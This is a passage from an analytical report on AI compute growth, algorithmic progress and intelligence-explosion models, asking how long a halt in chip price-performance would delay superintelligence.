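Local politics could add further delays. Opponents disrupted at least 45 data-centre projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to the research group Data Center Watch, cited in The Business Times' *OpenAI announces changes to how it handles data centres*. In November Texas elected a governor who wants an immediate moratorium on building data centres. Goldman Sachs, the other lead bank in Anthropic's share sale, thinks the elections pose only limited risks to AI investment.

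### Memory, factories and packaging

An AI processor needs fast memory chips beside it, and a shortage of either part limits how many complete units a manufacturer can sell. The supply of memory depends on how much factory space a few specialised companies have, mainly SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. According to Key4biz, customers have already reserved almost all the memory for AI systems that these companies will make in 2027 and 2028. This makes memory one of the first limits that buyers of more chips will reach.

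Morgan Stanley also calls memory a key bottleneck, but it expects price rises to moderate as supply increases. The two views are compatible, because production can grow even when customers have already ordered all of it. A buyer who suddenly wants twice as much will still have trouble getting it before 2029. Better processors help only to a limited extent, since a faster one usually needs more memory to run at full speed, and memory capacity per dollar has grown slowly.

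The supply of processors depends on the factories that can make the most advanced chips, above all TSMC's. AI companies can at first outbid the makers of phones and laptops for capacity in existing factories, but that capacity would run out quickly. If AI chips took up a quarter of advanced production and demand for them grew fourfold a year, they would take up all of it after one year. Further growth would then require new factories, which take years to build and equip. At current growth rates, AI chip production could plausibly reach this limit before 2030.

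Packaging has its own production lines. TSMC plans larger packages that will each hold more silicon, so customers who want more of them will also need more packaging capacity. Manufacturers can probably expand packaging faster than chip production because it doesn't require printing the smallest features. But TSMC and its suppliers will invest only if they believe demand will last, because a new plant needs many years of sales to pay for itself.

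Delays can hold back spending even when a company has the money. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its planned capital spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. The cut is about 3% of its budget, so the effect so far is small.

### Communication between chips

Doubling the number of chips doesn't always double the speed of training, because the chips have to work together. Training proceeds in steps:

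1. Each group of chips processes a different batch of examples and calculates how the model's parameters should change.
2. The groups exchange their results and combine them.
3. Every group updates its copy of the model and begins the next step.

Training steps have to happen in order, so the length of a training run limits how many there can be. If each step takes at least two seconds, a 100-day run can fit at most about 4.3 million. A developer with more chips can process more examples per step, but beyond a certain number the extra examples mostly repeat information from the others. The developer can instead divide the model among more chips, but the chips then have to exchange data more often.

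A chip that is four times as fast avoids some of these problems, because the developer doesn't have to coordinate four times as many chips. For a single training run, buying more chips is therefore a worse substitute for better ones than the cost formula suggests. Faster links between chips, such as the optical connections that TSMC plans to put inside its packages, would help.

Communication matters much less when the work divides into independent parts. A company can serve a million users with many copies of a model that never exchange data. In reinforcement learning, separate copies can attempt different problems and share only the results. Developers can connect several sites to use more electricity than one location can supply. A signal takes only about five milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre, so the main difficulty is moving enough data between sites.

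### Whether growth has to slow around 2030

The philosopher Toby Ord and Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, both argue that growth must slow around 2030 because spending can't keep multiplying. Goldman Sachs expects annualised AI spending to reach $1.4 trillion by the end of 2027, equivalent to nearly 4% of the US economy, according to CNA's *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* (2026). If spending then grew 2.5-fold a year, it would equal about 10% of the economy at the end of 2028, 25% a year later and over 60% at the end of 2030. Companies outside the US would pay for some of this, but they couldn't support such growth for long either.

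Epoch AI was more optimistic in 2024, when it studied whether electricity, chip production, training data and communication delays would limit the growth of training by 2030. It found that training compute could probably keep growing about fourfold a year until then, which would multiply it about 4,000-fold over six years. The study was mainly about what is technically possible, so it doesn't contradict Todd and Ord, who are concerned with what people can afford. Epoch AI's later sales figures fit both views so far. The chips sold in 2025 still had three times the total performance of those sold the year before, but spending grew much more slowly than in 2024.

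The argument for a slowdown is convincing, but the exact year is uncertain. If the forecasts by UBS and Morgan Stanley are right, most of the slowdown would come earlier, in 2028. But developers could keep making their largest training runs bigger for a year or two by using a greater share of the chips they already have.

Once spending grows no faster than the economy, most of the growth in physical compute has to come from better chips. Compute would then grow about 1.5-fold a year if price-performance kept improving at its usual rate, but only a few per cent a year if chips stopped improving. Buying more chips can therefore make up for a hardware plateau only while budgets are rising quickly.

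### If AI revenue kept pace with spending

Faster revenue growth would postpone the slowdown, because companies could pay for new chips with the income from old ones. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of about $130 billion in late 2026. If that grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach about $5 trillion in late 2030 and about $32 trillion two years later. World output was $118 trillion last year, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, so those revenues would equal roughly 4% and more than a quarter of it. Revenue could therefore support the present growth in spending past 2030, but only for a few years unless the world economy also began to grow much faster.

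To earn $5 trillion a year, AI companies would have to do a considerable share of the work that people are now paid for, or create new products of similar value. That would probably require systems much more capable than those of 2026. This makes the argument partly circular, because spending can continue long enough to produce very capable AI only if AI becomes capable enough along the way to fund it. Todd therefore expects either very powerful AI by around 2030 or a marked slowdown in progress.

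Even OpenAI's plan to raise its revenue from $36 billion to $350 billion in four years assumed growth of about 1.8-fold a year, less than 2.5-fold, and the company has since fallen behind its targets. If spending on training grew 1.8-fold a year, compute would grow about 2.6-fold a year with the usual improvement in chips and 1.8-fold without it, compared with fourfold a year over the last decade.

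## Whether better algorithms can replace better hardware

If chips stopped improving and budgets stopped growing, developers could still use better algorithms to get more out of their existing computers. By most estimates, better algorithms already add more to effective compute each year than better chips do. Whether these gains would continue on fixed hardware depends on their source and on whether AI systems can take over the work of finding them.

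### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by comparing how much training compute two models need to reach the same score. Suppose a 2023 model scores 60% on some test after 10^24 FLOP of training, and a 2025 model scores 60% after 10^23. The newer algorithms are ten times as efficient, a gain of about 3.2-fold a year. A developer can use them to train an equally good model for a tenth of the price. Or the developer can use the full 10^24 FLOP and get a result that would have taken 10^25 with the old methods, if the tenfold gain also holds for larger models.

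OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 in 2019. By 2026, the training needed to predict text equally well had fallen 700-fold, or about 2.5-fold a year, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

Few pairs of models have exactly the same score, so Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a formula to more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. It begins with a standard scaling law:

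loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and E is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is never fully predictable. The other letters are constants. *Algorithmic progress in language models* represents better algorithms as exponential growth over time in the effective values of N and D, as if later models were larger and had more data than they really do. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so if both effective values grew 1.7-fold a year, the compute needed for a given loss would fall about 2.9-fold each year.

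Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, compute efficiency grows about 2.8-fold a year (range 1.8 to 5.3).

The choice of target score can change such results a great deal. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains the problem using the AlexNet study behind Cotra's forecast. An old model can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so algorithms seem to matter less, but it might need an almost unlimited amount of compute to reach a hard one, which makes algorithms seem to explain nearly everything.

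### Estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year

Later estimates are higher. Genewein and colleagues take their sixfold figure from a December 2025 paper, also led by Ho, that combines many benchmarks into one scale. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of ability, it identifies the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model, and fits a line through them to estimate how fast the required compute fell.

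| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training of language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
| December 2025 paper | Modern models, many benchmarks | About 6-fold | 4.6 months |
| MIRI, median of the lines | Models of 2023–2025, all training | 16-fold | 2.9 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | Models of 2023–2025, all training | About 60-fold | 2 months |

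The estimates differ partly because the 2024 estimate covers only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. MIRI's figures also include post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions or to reason before it answers. By one estimate, switching to reasoning models was alone equivalent to using ten times more pre-training compute. However, a measure of training compute doesn't include the extra compute that these models use for each answer. Later models may also have seen more of the test questions during training.

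MIRI's figures are for "catch-up" progress, meaning how quickly the computing power needed to match an existing model falls. A developer catching up can copy the leader's methods or train a small model on a larger one's answers. The leader has nobody to copy, so a 60-fold gain for followers doesn't imply a 60-fold gain at the frontier. Even for catch-up progress, MIRI's author expected only about a 20-fold gain in the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

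Several other estimates are close to threefold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists a guess of about fourfold from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and a threefold estimate based on the falling price of using open models. These figures only mildly support the 2024 estimate, because one is a guess and the other concerns the cost of running models, not training them.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says tenfold or more is possible, but adds that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. It also suggests most of the progress may come from better training data. Developers can improve data without better chips, but some of these gains are hard to repeat. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering poor text out of the pre-training data gives a one-time boost, while developers may be able to keep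 producing better material for post-training.

### How much of the gain depends on scale

Genewein and colleagues multiply the growth of hardware, spending and algorithms, which treats the three as independent. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) challenge this assumption by trying to identify the inventions behind the algorithmic gains. The 2024 estimate implies that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

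They started with a small modern language model and replaced its components with older versions, one at a time. Most replacements changed its efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, the innovations they tested made the modern model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text one word at a time. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding published estimates for other innovations, including better data, raised the total to about 76, which is still 290 times too small.

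Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of many sizes to see whether the gains grew with scale. They compared LSTMs with Transformers, the design introduced in 2017 that most language models now use. To reach a loss of 5.3, which took a Transformer about 10^15 FLOP, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute. To reach a better loss of 4.4, it needed 29 times as much. The gap widens because of the exponents in the two fitted curves:

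- Transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × compute^(−0.093)
- LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × compute^(−0.067)

A loss of 1.9 is unavoidable. Halving the loss above that level takes about 1,700 times as much compute with a Transformer and about 31,000 times as much with an LSTM, so the Transformer's advantage grows 18-fold. Extrapolating to the compute used in 2023, about 10^22 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that switching to early Transformers had the same effect as using 352 times as much compute.

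Changing how developers divide compute between model size and data also became more valuable with scale. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended putting most extra compute into larger models. With 100 times more compute, a developer following this advice would make the model about 29 times larger but use only 3.5 times more data. In 2022, a study known as Chinchilla found that both should grow about equally, which would mean making each about ten times larger. The 2020 advice gets worse as compute budgets grow, and by 2023 correcting it was worth a factor of 3.7 in compute.

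Improvements that work equally well at any size contribute another factor of 2.6, bringing the total gain to about 3,360-fold, or 11.7 doublings. The two changes that depend on scale account for 10.4 of those doublings. A factor of 6.5 remains unexplained.

This is a serious problem for anyone who expects algorithms to replace hardware. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if a developer keeps the same modern design and only increases training compute at the usual rate, the design's efficiency appears to rise 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with a slightly simpler Transformer. If compute stopped growing, that apparent gain would disappear, leaving only the gains from new inventions. At a fixed 10^16 FLOP, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold over the period, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law gives in ten years. New inventions could also be harder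 to find, because an idea that helps only at large scale can look useless in a small test.

The size of the effect is very uncertain. The largest Transformer tested had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 figure extrapolates to tens of thousands of times more compute than that model used. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction moves the total from 3,360 to as low as 485 or as high as 35,860, even if the curves still match the measurements at 10^16 FLOP. The LSTMs might also have done better with more careful tuning. The study stops at 2023, before reasoning models became common, and the rapid catch-up that MIRI found is some evidence that smaller training runs have benefited more since then.

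Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of dependence on scale:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is algorithmic quality and T is training compute. If T stays at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further adds no capability until T grows. The paper also suggests, however, that researchers may have found so many large-scale methods because compute kept growing and those were the methods they needed. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work on a fixed budget, as university groups already do. This is plausible, but nobody knows how many such methods remain to be found. A halt in compute growth would probably slow algorithmic progress, perhaps a lot, without stopping it.

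### The software-only loop

AI systems could offset a slowdown by doing the research themselves. On fixed hardware, better algorithms would let a company run more AI researchers, which would then find better algorithms. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with a simple model in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month. The first two papers double efficiency, so the same computers can then run two AI researchers. Later doublings need more papers because the easy discoveries come first. The table compares two assumptions about how quickly the number of papers needed for each doubling rises.

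| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed, if they triple | Months | Papers needed, if they rise by half | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

If each doubling of efficiency needs three times as many papers as the one before, progress slows down. If it needs only one and a half times as many, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. Growth is then hyperbolic, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite after eight months. Real progress could be extremely fast until it neared physical limits.

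Eth and Davidson express the difference as a number r, which is how many times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one, so progress accelerates if r is above 1. For image recognition, an Epoch AI study put r at 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Each doubling would take 18% less time than the last if r is 1.4, but 19% more if it is 0.8. Estimates for other kinds of software range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

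They also expect an enormous number of AIs to be doing research. Training a model takes so much more compute than running it that a company could use its training computers to run hundreds of thousands of copies of a current model, and probably millions within a few years. This advantage would be much smaller at first if an AI needed thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thinking.

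The main weakness is the estimate of r. The image-recognition study measured research effort by the number of researchers, but they also had rapidly growing amounts of compute. If they needed that compute to make their discoveries, the estimate attributes too much of the progress to them. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that fixed compute would limit the number of experiments and that training new models takes time. They argue that better algorithms would also reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so the loop might continue anyway.

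### When compute becomes the bottleneck

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examine this with a production function, a formula for how much output a given combination of inputs produces. Their inputs are research compute K and research labour L, which can come from people or AI:

F(K, L) = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ sets the importance of compute, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, sets how easily labour can replace compute. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, so researchers who think harder can manage with fewer experiments. If σ is below 1, they are complements, so adding more of one helps little without more of the other. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), where K is compute and L is labour.

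The table shows research effort when compute stays at 1 and γ is one half.

| Labour | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 30 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 266 | 32 | 2.00 |

When σ is 0.5, effort can at most double, however many AI researchers a company runs. The first tenfold increase in labour provides about 80% of the possible gain, and after that compute is the bottleneck.

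If labour and compute are substitutes, Whitfill and Wu's condition for explosive growth is the same as Eth and Davidson's: r must be above 1. When σ is exactly 1, r must be higher because labour contributes only part of the effort. With r at 1.4, for example, the loop would accelerate only if labour's weight were above 71%. If labour and compute are complements, the loop accelerates only if new ideas become so much easier to find that even a fixed team of humans would eventually cause an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

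One estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, uses 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period. If the companies responded by using a lot more compute per employee, compute and researchers are probably good substitutes. This approach gave a σ of 2.58, well above 1.

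But researchers may need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, which have grown very quickly. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis, replacing a company's total compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could afford. The price of one such experiment had risen faster than wages, and the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

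Neither result is reliable enough to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. This makes the number of frontier experiments constant, which may have produced much of the second result. The assumption is also doubtful, since Epoch AI estimated, in a figure cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The first result fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the critical value of 1, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently.

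Gundlach and colleagues' findings favour the version based on frontier experiments, because small tests can miss improvements that matter at large scale. But researchers who learned to predict large-scale results from small experiments could save a great deal of compute. Better data on σ would help more than further theory. For example, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models both how much research AI can do with each unit of compute and how many tasks still need a human, but acknowledges that its model can't show when a shortage of compute for experiments or training would prevent an explosion.

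### Whether the loop can sustain itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the loop from recent data. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without more human researchers, more compute or any other outside input. It requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1:

1. **The return to research.** Algorithmic efficiency and total research effort, which includes compute, have both roughly tripled each year. Dividing one growth rate by the other gives 1.
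2. **The effect of algorithms on capability.** Cunningham and colleagues measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Their value of 6.5 means that doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points.
3. **The effect of capability on research.** This is how much each extra point on the index raises research productivity, and it is the hardest quantity to measure.

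Each point has to raise research productivity by at least 15%, since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is about 1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company released in February 2025. In a survey, Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. Even if that is accurate, and the gain was close to zero when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released, productivity rose by only 9% per point. A rise of 15% per point would have made staff roughly ten times as productive.

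The conclusion depends on how fast algorithms improve. If the rate is sixfold a year and research effort still triples, the return to research is 1.6 and the threshold falls to about 9%, the same as the estimate. At tenfold, it falls to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough. But fourfold is probably an overestimate of the productivity gain, and research effort may now be growing faster than threefold. Either would raise the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation very rough and think the effect of capability on research is increasing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

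A separate experiment at METR suggests that AI agents doing research run out of ideas quickly. METR asked agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that hobbyists compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but nearly stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. People kept finding improvements for about $2,500 per 1% gain in speed. If this pattern holds for other research, running more copies of the same AI would achieve little, and the loop would depend on each generation being better than the last.

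AI could also speed up one part of the work and leave another unchanged. If two processes each account for half the cost of training and AI makes one of them free, training becomes only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce "growth spurts", which end when the unchanged part becomes the bottleneck.

### What AI companies report about their own research

AI companies have published several figures on how much their own systems contribute to research. Cunningham and colleagues collect four of them:

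- At Anthropic, the amount of code that each engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.
- Anthropic's staff reported the fourfold gain in productivity used in the calculation above.
- When Anthropic compared research decisions by people and by Claude, its Mythos Preview model made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025.
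- At OpenAI, the share of research compute used to run AI for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months, according to the company's July 2026 announcement of GPT-5.6.

None of these figures measures how much faster research has become. OpenAI's figure measures how much compute the company uses for AI coding, not what the company gains from it. The figure is a share, so it must have been at most 1% before it grew 100-fold. It could have risen from 0.1% to 10% or from 0.5% to 50%, and we can't tell which from the announcement that Cunningham and colleagues quote. Lines of code are closer to a measure of output, but AI often writes longer programs than a person would, and engineers may use it for minor tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

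The speed-up from AI cannot be calculated from its share of the work alone, even if that share is measured perfectly. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which 40 go to writing code, 40 to waiting for experiments and 20 to deciding what to try. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, the project takes 65 days, a speed-up of about 1.5. If AI does all the coding instantly, the project still takes 60 days, which is only about 1.7 times as fast. Shortening the 40 days of waiting requires either additional compute or experiments that use less of it, and with fixed hardware only the second is possible.

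People's estimates of their own productivity are also unreliable. In METR's 2026 survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4-fold to 2-fold, well below the figure from Anthropic's staff. An earlier METR experiment timed experienced programmers on real tasks and found that the AI tools of early 2025 slowed them down. Today's tools are much better, but companies have not published a comparable experiment on their own research. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, which would also measure σ directly. They admit that this would be expensive, and suggest a cheaper substitute in which companies ask their managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

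## How long a hardware plateau would delay superintelligence

A hardware plateau is a lasting stop, or near stop, in the growth of price-performance. Someone who thinks that a plateau would prevent superintelligence, and not merely delay it, has to accept four premises:

1. Price-performance stops growing.
2. Developers can't make up for this by buying more chips.
3. Better algorithms can't make up for it either.
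4. Superintelligence needs more effective compute than developers already have.

If all four are true, effective compute stays below the required level and superintelligence doesn't arrive. The conclusion no longer follows if any one of them is false:

- If chips keep getting cheaper, any fixed requirement eventually becomes affordable.
- If developers can keep buying more chips, they can meet the requirement at today's prices by spending more.
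- If algorithms keep improving, the physical compute required falls until existing computers can supply it.
- If existing computers are already powerful enough, researchers lack only the right program.

The premises also have to be true at the same time. Price-performance was still growing in 2025, and spending probably can't keep multiplying much beyond 2030, so if a plateau began today, developers could still make up for it for several years by spending more on hardware. How far algorithms could replace hardware is still uncertain.

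The fourth premise is the hardest to check. In 2020, the supercomputer Fugaku exceeded Carlsmith's main range for the brain's computing power, so the hardware to run one human-level mind may already exist. But Cotra's estimates for training a transformative system start at about 10^31 FLOP, far more than the 10^23 used to train GPT-3, and superintelligence is a higher target than a transformative system. The premise is therefore plausible, but nobody knows how large the shortfall is.

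### The delay for a millionfold increase

Suppose that superintelligence needs a million times today's effective compute. This figure is an assumption chosen for illustration, and no evidence singles it out. If effective compute grows by a constant factor each year, the wait is:

years = log(1,000,000) / log(growth factor per year)

The table starts with the annual growth factors from Genewein and colleagues, which are 1.5 for chips, 2.5 for spending and 3 for algorithms. It then holds spending constant and lowers the factor for algorithms to 1.5.

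| Other sources of growth | Years if chips improve | Years if chips don't improve | Delay due to the plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending 2.5-fold, algorithms 3-fold | 5.7 | 6.9 | About 1 year |
| Spending flat, algorithms 3-fold | 9.2 | 12.6 | About 3 years |
| Spending flat, algorithms 1.5-fold | 17 | 34 | 17 years |

The same plateau delays superintelligence by one year in the top row and seventeen in the bottom row, because chips contribute a sixth of the growth in the first case and half in the second. Anyone who predicts a long delay must therefore also expect spending growth and algorithmic progress to slow.

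A more realistic case is that spending grows 2.5-fold a year for four more years and then stays flat, while algorithms keep improving at their present pace. The wait is then 6.7 years if chips keep improving and 9.2 years if they don't.

Each of these times is proportional to the logarithm of the target increase. A thousandfold increase would take half as long as a millionfold one, and a trillionfold increase would take twice as long as a millionfold one.

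The calculation could greatly overestimate the delay if AI takes over the research. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines a case in which compute and research labour are complements, so even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could speed up software progress only about 30-fold. That would still cut the 12.6-year wait in the table to five months. No company has unlimited researchers, so the real speed-up would be smaller.

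Software also can't improve forever on the same computers. In the model in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, progress slows as AI software approaches "effective limits" on how efficient it can become. If a millionfold gain were needed and those limits allowed only a thousandfold, faster research could not make up the difference.

### Why a plateau mattered more in 1998

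Bostrom's 1998 calculation had a single growth term, the speed of the fastest computer. If that speed stops growing, the yearly growth factor is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so the formula no longer gives a date.

Bostrom thought that even massive extra funding for chips would add little computing power in the short term. At the price per operation of the $94 million supercomputer he cited, a machine at his lower threshold of 10^14 ops would have cost about $3.1 billion, and one at his upper threshold of 10^17 ops about $3.1 trillion. A plateau in 1997 would therefore have put the upper threshold out of reach. Even after adjusting for inflation, the machine at the lower threshold would have cost a small fraction of Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026, if engineers could have connected that many processors.

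He also mentioned a project to get 10^13 ops from the home computers of 100,000 volunteers. At that rate, 10^14 ops would have taken a million volunteers and 10^17 ops a billion. He did not include this approach when estimating his dates, but treated it as one more reason to expect computing power to keep growing.

### Time horizons under slower compute growth

The table above treats progress in algorithms as independent of compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, make the opposite assumption, that compute for experiments drives algorithmic progress. They forecast METR's time horizon, which expresses the difficulty of tasks an AI can complete as the time a skilled person needs for them. Their model has two equations:

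horizon = F(A × C)

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

Here C is training compute, E is the compute used for experiments and A is the quality of algorithms, so A × C is effective compute. F is whatever function turns effective compute into a time horizon. The exponent λ sets how much it helps to run more experiments, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

The result follows in three steps:

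1. A can grow at a steady rate only if E^λ rises as fast as A^β. In the long run, the growth rate of algorithms is therefore λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute.
2. From 2019 to 2025, compute and time horizons both grew at roughly constant rates. The model can reproduce this only if each doubling of effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor.
3. The growth rate of the horizon is therefore proportional to the growth rate of compute. If compute slows from fourfold to twofold growth a year, which halves the number of doublings, the horizon also doubles half as often.

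Whitfill and colleagues tested the second step on two families of language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. On logarithmic scales, horizon and compute followed roughly a straight line over about four orders of magnitude, with similar slopes across models and benchmarks. The evidence is limited because it covers only two families and most of the horizons were estimated from other benchmarks. The line also flattened somewhat for the largest models.

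One forecast uses OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI would then be able to complete tasks that take a person a month, with 50% reliability, in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown. If growth halves in 2028, a milestone due in 2029 arrives in 2030, but one due in 2035 arrives in 2042. Requiring higher reliability also makes a milestone harder. METR (2026) points out that some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, so useful automation could be delayed longer than a forecast based on a 50% success rate suggests. Superintelligence is a much harder milestone than any of these, so its delay could be longer still.

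Two changes to the assumptions have very different effects:

- **Human researchers.** When Whitfill and colleagues added labour to the model, using estimates for OpenAI, halving compute growth reduced horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.
- **Diminishing returns.** If the flattening in the test data is real, each doubling of the horizon takes more compute than the one before. The delay for a one-week horizon then rises from two years to seven.

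Whitfill and colleagues forecast the effect of slower spending, assuming that computing power per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate. Their proportional rule can also give a rough estimate of the effect of a hardware plateau. The next table starts from the seven-month doubling time they used and applies the growth factors from Genewein and colleagues.

| Case | Growth of compute per year | Doubling time of the horizon |
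|---|---|---|
| Spending and chips both grow | 3.75-fold | 7 months |
| Chips stop improving | 2.5-fold | 10 months |
| Spending stops growing | 1.5-fold | 23 months |
| Both stop | None | Keeps getting longer |

In the last case algorithms still improve, but each gain takes longer than the previous one because the number of experiments per year is fixed. Progress is therefore much slower than in the 12.6-year row of the earlier table, where algorithms kept tripling in efficiency on flat compute. The link between compute and algorithms also lengthens the delay in the milder case, where spending keeps growing. With Whitfill and colleagues' value of 0.95 for λ/β, the plateau delays a millionfold gain in effective compute by about 2.4 years, twice the delay in the earlier table.

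Their model leaves out AI researchers, so it can't produce a software-only intelligence explosion, and they acknowledge that this assumption is contestable. *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity*, a forum comment, gives such an explosion about even odds. If one happened, the proportional rule would no longer hold.

The dates already look too late. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), horizons since 2024 have doubled every 89 days, more than twice as fast as the seven-month trend. The choice of tasks explains part of the difference, since METR's older task set gave 109 days. But the training compute of the largest models didn't start growing twice as fast in 2024, so something else must have contributed, perhaps the spread of reasoning models. This weakens the claim that horizon growth simply follows compute growth. A slowdown in compute growth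 could still delay later milestones, but data from before 2025 can't show how long the delay would be.

### Whether the hardware or the software arrives first

A hardware plateau matters much less if software is what limits AI progress. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examined the claim that cheap human-level processing power would lead to human-level AI within about two decades. Sandberg summarised their reply in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), writing that hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science had grown 20-fold, but AI had not improved nearly as much.

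Their explanation was that AI progress depends on rare insights and on experiments that researchers have to do one after another, because each depends on the results of earlier ones. Ten thousand people working for one year therefore probably can't do what a thousand can do in ten. If this is the bottleneck, a hardware plateau would hardly change when superintelligence arrives.

It could change what happens afterwards. Shulman and Sandberg compared two cases:

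- **Hardware is the bottleneck.** The first human-level AI uses nearly all the computing power its developers can afford. They can't run many more copies until they get more hardware, so the transition to superintelligence is at first only as fast as hardware growth.
- **Software is the bottleneck.** Computers keep improving for years after they are powerful enough. When someone finally writes the program, developers can immediately run it very fast or in many copies, and the transition may be abrupt.

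The surplus in the second case is called a "hardware overhang". AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines this as a situation where people can divert large amounts of computing hardware to powerful AI as soon as the software exists. Salamon (2011), of the Singularity Institute, argued that if software is the bottleneck, the first human-level AIs might run at far more than human speed. A prediction of an intelligence explosion therefore doesn't have to rely on future chips. Muehlhauser (2012), writing with Salamon, argued that an explosion was likely after human-level AI without assuming that Moore's law would continue.

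A hardware plateau is one way to get a late but smooth transition, which Sandberg concluded was hard to argue for coherently. Suppose that the software arrives 20 years after a human-level machine becomes affordable. If price-performance grows 1.5-fold a year, the same budget will by then pay for about 3,300 copies. If chips stop improving after five years, it will pay for fewer than eight. The transition would still be late, but developers would have much less spare hardware to speed it up.

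Modern AI doesn't fully fit either case. The success of larger training runs suggests that hardware was a more serious limit than Shulman and Sandberg thought in 2010. But developers can have a large overhang even when hardware is the bottleneck, because the computers that train a model can also run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, by Forethought's estimate. So even if superintelligence arrives early, the transition may not be gradual, and a plateau in chip-making wouldn't remove this kind of overhang.

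### Which routes a plateau affects most

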